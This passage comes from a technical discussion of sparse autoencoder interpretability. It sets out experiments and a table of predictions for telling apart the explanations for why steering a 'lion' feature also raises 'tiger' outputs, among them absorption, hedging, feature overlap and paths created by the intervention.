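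This would show that the general direction causes the effect on tigers, but not that the dictionary is at fault. A model could store lions and tigers in directions with a cosine of 0.5, and steering would then have the same 2:1 effect on the two logits. Showing absorption requires evidence that the model has a separate concept for big cats. The clearest sign would be a "big cat" feature that is active on tigers and unnamed cats but inactive on lions, even though a probe still detects the general concept on lions.

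The encoder also needs a check, because overlap can make a feature active for the wrong reason. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes iterative encoders that reduce the evidence for one feature when another already explains it. If such an encoder, used with the same dictionary, stops "lion" from activating on tiger texts, the original encoder caused the false activation. Changing the encoder would not repair a mixed decoder direction. The earlier results the paper reviews show better reconstruction in some tests but little improvement in detection.

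One test for hedging is to find the closest matching feature in a larger dictionary, which should contain less of any concept that hedging had added. Absorption and combined features usually become more common in larger dictionaries, so a side effect that remains is harder to interpret. A Matryoshka dictionary has the opposite trade-off, so it is a useful second comparison.

Another test is to train a second dictionary from a different seed and look for a similar feature. If there is none, the original feature may be an accident. But the two dictionaries may instead divide the same space differently, so the experimenter should also steer along the combination of the second dictionary's features that best approximates the original direction.

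**Tracing.** Finally, the experimenter finds later features that become more active when "lion" is steered up, and holds them at their unsteered values one at a time. If holding a "big cat" feature this way removes the effect, and that feature is also active on ordinary texts about lions, the model normally uses that path. If the path is active only under steering, the intervention is the more likely cause.

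The table gives the result that each explanation predicts and the main reason why it might remain uncertain.

| Explanation | Predicted result | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Label too narrow | The feature is strongly active on held-out tiger texts | Interference can also cause activity on tigers |
| Competition between tokens | "Tiger" gains probability without gaining on untargeted tokens | A push that raises all the comparison tokens looks the same |
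| Excessive steering | Tigers appear only above the normal range, often with unrelated directions too | A real link may appear only above a threshold in a later layer |
| Overlap in the model | Lion and tiger directions found without the SAE overlap, and the effect persists across dictionaries | A shared big-cat concept produces the same cosine |
| Absorption | The general big-cat feature is silent on lions, and removing its direction from "lion" removes the tigers | Removing a shared direction also works if the model itself overlaps the cats |
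| Hedging | The matching feature in a wider dictionary has less effect on tigers | The wider dictionary may introduce absorption or split the feature |
| Composite feature | The feature responds mainly to lions and tigers together, and its direction contains both | Its strongest texts may resemble those of a broad big-cat feature |
| Curved concept | Tigers lie between the original answer and lions on a measured curve | A straight direction with a head start for "tiger" gives the same order of answers |
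| Accident of training | No similar feature appears with a second seed, and ablation does little | Another dictionary may represent the same space with different features |
| Shared processing in later layers | Tracing finds a path to "tiger" that ordinary lion texts also use | The later dictionary may be mislabelled or leave part of the path in its error |
| Path created by the intervention | The path is active after steering but not on ordinary lion texts | A small sample of texts may miss a rare but normal use |

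More than one row can apply to the same feature. Suppose steering raises the gap between "tiger" and "elephant" by 2, and removing the big-cat direction reduces this rise to 0.5. If the general feature also fails to activate on lions, absorption could account for the 1.5 that disappears, but the remaining 0.5 needs another explanation. Repeating the test on new prompts would show whether that remainder is stable or specific to the sentence about the zoo.
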